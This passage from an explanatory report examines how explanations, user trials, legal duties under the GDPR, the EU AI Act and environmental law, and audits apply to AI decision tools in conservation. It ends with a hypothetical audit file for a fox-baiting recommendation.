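Here p is the share of advice that is right, f is the share of right advice that people follow, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. In the 100-case example, p was 0.8 and explanations raised accuracy from 74 to 77 per cent. If the system moved to a new region where only 60 per cent of its advice was right, and people kept following right advice and rejecting wrong advice at the same rates as before, accuracy would be 68 per cent without explanations and 61.5 per cent with them. At these rates, explanations improve accuracy only where the system is right more than about 74 per cent of the time.

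A trial of this size can detect only large effects. If the number of faults people catch has a standard deviation of two, groups of 20 have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 1.8 faults. Detecting an effect on accuracy as large as the one in the Siemens factory would take about 17 people in each group, and detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 standard deviations would take nearly 2,000. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore leave the agency without evidence of a benefit large enough to be worth paying for, though the explanations might still be of some use.

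Adding more cases helps less than adding more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. An agency with only ten managers could have each of them judge half the cases with explanations and half without, in random order. Each manager is then compared with themselves, which removes the effect of differences in skill between managers. But what managers learn from the explanations may carry over to the cases without them, and Haag excluded such designs for that reason.

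If the agency has enough staff, it should add a group that decides without the AI. It should also compare its results with those it would have got if people had accepted all the AI's advice. In the used-car experiment, that comparison showed that people's judgement made the results worse. An agency that finds the same might ask staff to check only for specific faults, such as wrong dates and moved cameras, instead of reconsidering every recommendation.

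In this trial, a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. If the real system is wrong only one time in 50, staff may become less alert and catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the trial suggests. If staff agree, the agency could occasionally add cases with known faults to their normal work, count how many they catch, and tell them straight away which ones they missed.

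## What regulators and courts can require and check

An agency can choose whether to run such a trial, but the law may require it to give reasons, keep records or let an inspector examine the system. Different people make these demands, and each demand requires a different kind of answer.

| Demand | Example | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a person affected by a decision | A landholder asks why the agency refused permission to clear scrub | An explanation of which data the agency used and how they led to the refusal |
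| Information for the person operating the system | A ranger has to decide whether to act on an alert | Test results for similar sites, known limits, and a way to reject the output |
| Evidence for an authority | An inspector suspects that a detector misses bats near roads | Records and independent tests, then access to the model's internals if these leave the question open |

A landholder has little use for a network's weights, and an inspector can't establish a pattern from one refusal.

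### Reasons for the person affected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about the assessment, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding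 asked the CJEU what information the company had to provide.

According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, may be appropriate. Giving her only the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation.

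The words "actually applied" appear to rule out a list of reasons that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it. The explanation therefore has to be faithful to the model, although the press release doesn't prescribe a method or a test for this.

A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to cooperate with requests for this information.

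These rights cover only part of conservation. Advice to bait foxes uses no personal data, and a company that owns land can't rely on rights that belong to individuals. A farmer might be able to, but an agency could argue that an official usually makes the final decision. An earlier CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens that defence. The court held in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* says the Austrian case builds on this ruling. A court could reason the same way about a habitat score. An agency whose officials followed the score in 495 of 500 cases would struggle to show that they made the decisions.

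The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act (2024), adds a separate right in Article 86. The article requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This duty applies even when a person made the final choice. In *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), Covington expects courts to draw on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling when they interpret Article 86.

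In an adequate reply, the agency might say that the model scored the site at 0.81, that officials refuse any application for a site scoring above 0.75 unless a survey contradicts the score, and that nobody had surveyed this site. The agency could also say which records raised the score, without examining the network's internal workings.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those listed for critical infrastructure. It doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

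### Whether a conservation system is high-risk

Most conservation systems are not high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that only the uses the annex names within those areas count. The annex does not name fox-baiting advice, species distribution models or bat detectors.

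The classification depends on the use intended by the provider (the organisation that develops or markets the system). The list covers a system that screens applicants for a ranger's job, but normally not one that advises an agency to stop looking for the last population of a species.

Tools that help officials decide on environmental permits also seem to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, uses software that scores applications for public permits or licences as its example when discussing bias in systems that are not high-risk. A landholder who is refused permission to clear habitat would therefore not normally have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

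Conservation software is more likely to be high-risk when it assesses people:

- cameras that identify passers-by from their faces;
- software that assigns patrols according to rangers' individual behaviour, or rates their performance;
- a system that wardens with police powers use to assess whether a particular person is likely to poach.

A camera that reports only that someone is present would probably fall outside these categories, as would a map of where poachers are likely to set snares.

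An agency can't avoid the classification by having an official approve every output, or by buying face detection and face matching as separate modules. The European Commission would look at the purpose of the combined system. An agency that repurposes a wildlife tool to identify suspects may also take on the provider's duties. These guidelines were a draft for consultation in May 2026 and are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

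The AI Act's detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Ammar and colleagues cite the Act as already mandating safety, protection of rights and transparency, which is misleading for most of the tools they describe. Article 4 does apply to ordinary conservation tools. It requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the amendment they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

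### Information for the operator

Articles 13 and 14 are a useful model for a contract even when they don't bind the supplier. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to keep its logs. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier must therefore always report accuracy, but may be able to comply without explaining individual outputs.

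Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when something has gone wrong, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article mentions tools for interpreting outputs, but doesn't require an inherently interpretable model or a particular method such as SHAP.

For a bat detector, compliant instructions might state the share of calls it misses for each species and warn that nobody has tested it beside motorways. An operator could act on that information without knowing how the network distinguishes two species. The instructions can't show whether staff will reject a wrong identification. An authority checking oversight should therefore ask for the results of a trial with users, as well as a description of the override button.

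### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Articles 13 and 14 don't yet apply. The amendment moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a safety component, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and setting up national authorities had been delayed. Conservation agencies are often public bodies, and existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

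The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter and the amendment doesn't change it, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. In its draft, the European Commission says that the "corresponding obligations" are postponed too, but not whether Article 86 is one of them. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly or, for public authorities, the 2030 deadline arrives. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can enforce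 Article 86 before December 2027.

A person seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III already lists the uses and that the lawmakers postponed only three sections. The deployer's argument looks stronger, mainly because of Article 111(2), but a court will have to decide. An agency that already uses such a system to make decisions about people can avoid the dispute by explaining those decisions now.

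### Reasons and science in environmental law

Environmental law often requires authorities to give reasons for a decision, whether or not it involved AI or personal data. Under the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, an authority that decides on a major project must publish the main reasons for its decision. A local wildlife group can read them even if the decision doesn't affect its members' property. If a model's output was one of the main reasons, the authority would find it hard to defend leaving it out.

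Under EU law, an authority may approve an activity that could affect a protected site only if it is certain, beyond reasonable scientific doubt, that the activity will not harm the site. The CJEU set this standard in *Waddenzee* (2004), a case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea. An AI system's report of "no bats detected" doesn't meet it by itself.

Suppose a recorder and its software have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a roost on any night when bats are there. If the nights are independent, the chance of missing the bats on three nights in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, and on six nights it is 0.4 per cent. But a cold week could make detection less likely on all six nights. The authority needs the 60 per cent figure for this calculation, and it has to come from tests at known roosts because a heatmap of the recording doesn't provide it.

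In the United States, the Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to use the best scientific and commercial data available when they check whether their actions would jeopardise a listed species. Courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions, for instance when the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

In *Lands Council v. Powell* (2005), the federal appeals court for the western states applied this kind of review to a computer model. The US Forest Service had used the model, WATSED, to predict how a logging project in Idaho would affect sediment in streams. The court found that WATSED left out relevant variables and that the agency had not disclosed this shortcoming in its environmental impact statement. The court also objected that the agency had estimated soil conditions from samples taken elsewhere without testing the soil at the logging site.

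A larger panel of the same court deferred more to the Forest Service in *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008). It let the agency use the amount of suitable habitat as a stand-in for the presence of a small owl, and said judges should not act as a panel of scientists or require field tests in every case. The agency still had to explain its conclusions and why it considered the evidence reliable.

Such challenges have since become harder. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the content of environmental reviews. The White House has also withdrawn its regulations on those reviews, including one on scientific accuracy that the 2005 ruling relied on.

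Neither of the Lands Council cases involved AI, but the judges' reasoning would also apply to a neural network. They wanted to know what the model left out and why the agency trusted it. Ranking the inputs WATSED used would not have revealed the ones it omitted. An agency relying on a model should publish the model's known gaps along with the prediction.

### Explanations or audits

Consumer groups argue that people can't challenge a decision they don't understand. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should let people recognise violations of their rights. BEUC wants it to cover the system's purpose, the specific data used, and how those data led to the outcome.

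The opposing view is that validation, records and independent tests protect people better than explanations do, because many faults show up only across a large number of cases. If a habitat model wrongly restricted 2 per cent of large estates and 8 per cent of small farms, every farmer could receive a faithful explanation and none would discover the difference. An auditor who compared 200 properties of each kind with field surveys would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 100 of each, the auditor would expect to find two errors among the estates and eight among the farms, and a gap that large could arise about one time in ten even if the true error rates were equal.

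An audit does little for a farmer whose land has been wrongly restricted because of a misidentified animal. Even if the auditor approves the model, the farmer needs to know which record led to the restriction and how to correct it. So when an agency restricts what people can do, it should pay for both explanations and audits. When the agency uses a model for advice on baiting in its own reserve, where the main risk is to the marsupials, it should spend most of the money on records and tests.

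Auditors also need different levels of access for different questions. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) describes seven levels. At the lowest, an auditor can only observe the system indirectly and work through a checklist. In the middle, the auditor can measure the model's errors by comparing its outputs with what really happened. At the highest, the auditor can see everything, including the training data and the model's design. More access allows more detailed findings but reveals more of the supplier's confidential information.

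This scheme is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and some of its authors work for Holistic AI, which sells AI auditing. It still helps an agency avoid paying for access it doesn't need. An auditor needs recordings from roads and the correct identifications to find out whether a detector misses bats near roads, but may need the training data to find out why. That data could contain almost no traffic noise, for example.

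The AI Act follows a similar order. Under Article 74, authorities supervising high-risk systems can obtain documentation and datasets, but they can demand source code only when they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. These powers don't help an environmental regulator with an ordinary wildlife model, so the regulator needs powers under environmental law or an agency contract that guarantees access.

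For high-stakes ecological decisions, Ammar and colleagues recommend standard records of a model's design, training settings, versions and data. They add that equipment that analyses data in the field needs minimum logs and a record of what it discards. If a camera deletes every frame that its software classifies as empty, nobody can later count the animals it missed. Keeping a random 1 per cent of those frames would allow an estimate and take little storage.

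There is little evidence that explanations help auditors find faults. The people who rated the faulty dog classifiers were not professional auditors, and the AI agents that used descriptions of a model's activations were looking for tendencies that researchers had planted. An auditor should therefore start with tests on known cases and use explanations to investigate the failures, as in the harbour seal study.

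### An audit file for one recommendation

The file below covers one autumn's advice at the hypothetical marsupial reserve. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Bait foxes instead of surveying marsupials, 9 April 2026 |
| Permitted use | Choosing between these two actions at this reserve |
| System | Version 2.3, with a stored copy, its training records and the random seed |
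| Inputs | 60 foxes on camera; 85 marsupials at the last count, in 2024; last fire in 2025 |
| Corrections | The fire date was first entered as 2011. The manager corrected it and ran the system again |
| Objective | Marsupials alive in 20 years, minus the cost of management, with the published weights attached |
| Expected values | Bait 42, survey 41, do nothing 30 |
| Reason | The advice changes to a survey at 57 foxes or fewer. Staff confirmed this by running the system at every count from 0 to 500 |
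| Tests | Chose the better action in 164 of 200 simulated autumns, but in only 31 of the 50 that followed a recent fire |
| Known gaps | No data on ravens; no field test of the advice after a fire |
| Decision | Survey first. The manager chose this before seeing the advice and kept to it, because the values are close and the system is less reliable after fire |
| People affected | Two neighbours worried about poison and their dogs; the manager's contact details and the procedure for objections |
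| Follow-up | Survey in May, and bait in June if there are fewer than 70 marsupials |

The corrected fire date shows why the file should break down test results by circumstance. The system was right in 82 per cent of all simulated autumns but in only 62 per cent of those after a recent fire, and the lower figure applies to this reserve. Both figures hold only if the simulation behaves like the real reserve, so the agency should add results from later surveys.

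The agency also has to keep the file long enough to learn from it. The AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but marsupial populations may take years to respond to baiting, so ten years would be a more sensible minimum here.

To check the file, someone from outside the agency should load the stored version, enter the inputs and see whether it produces the three expected values. If it doesn't, the agency can't show that the reason and the test results describe the system that gave the advice.
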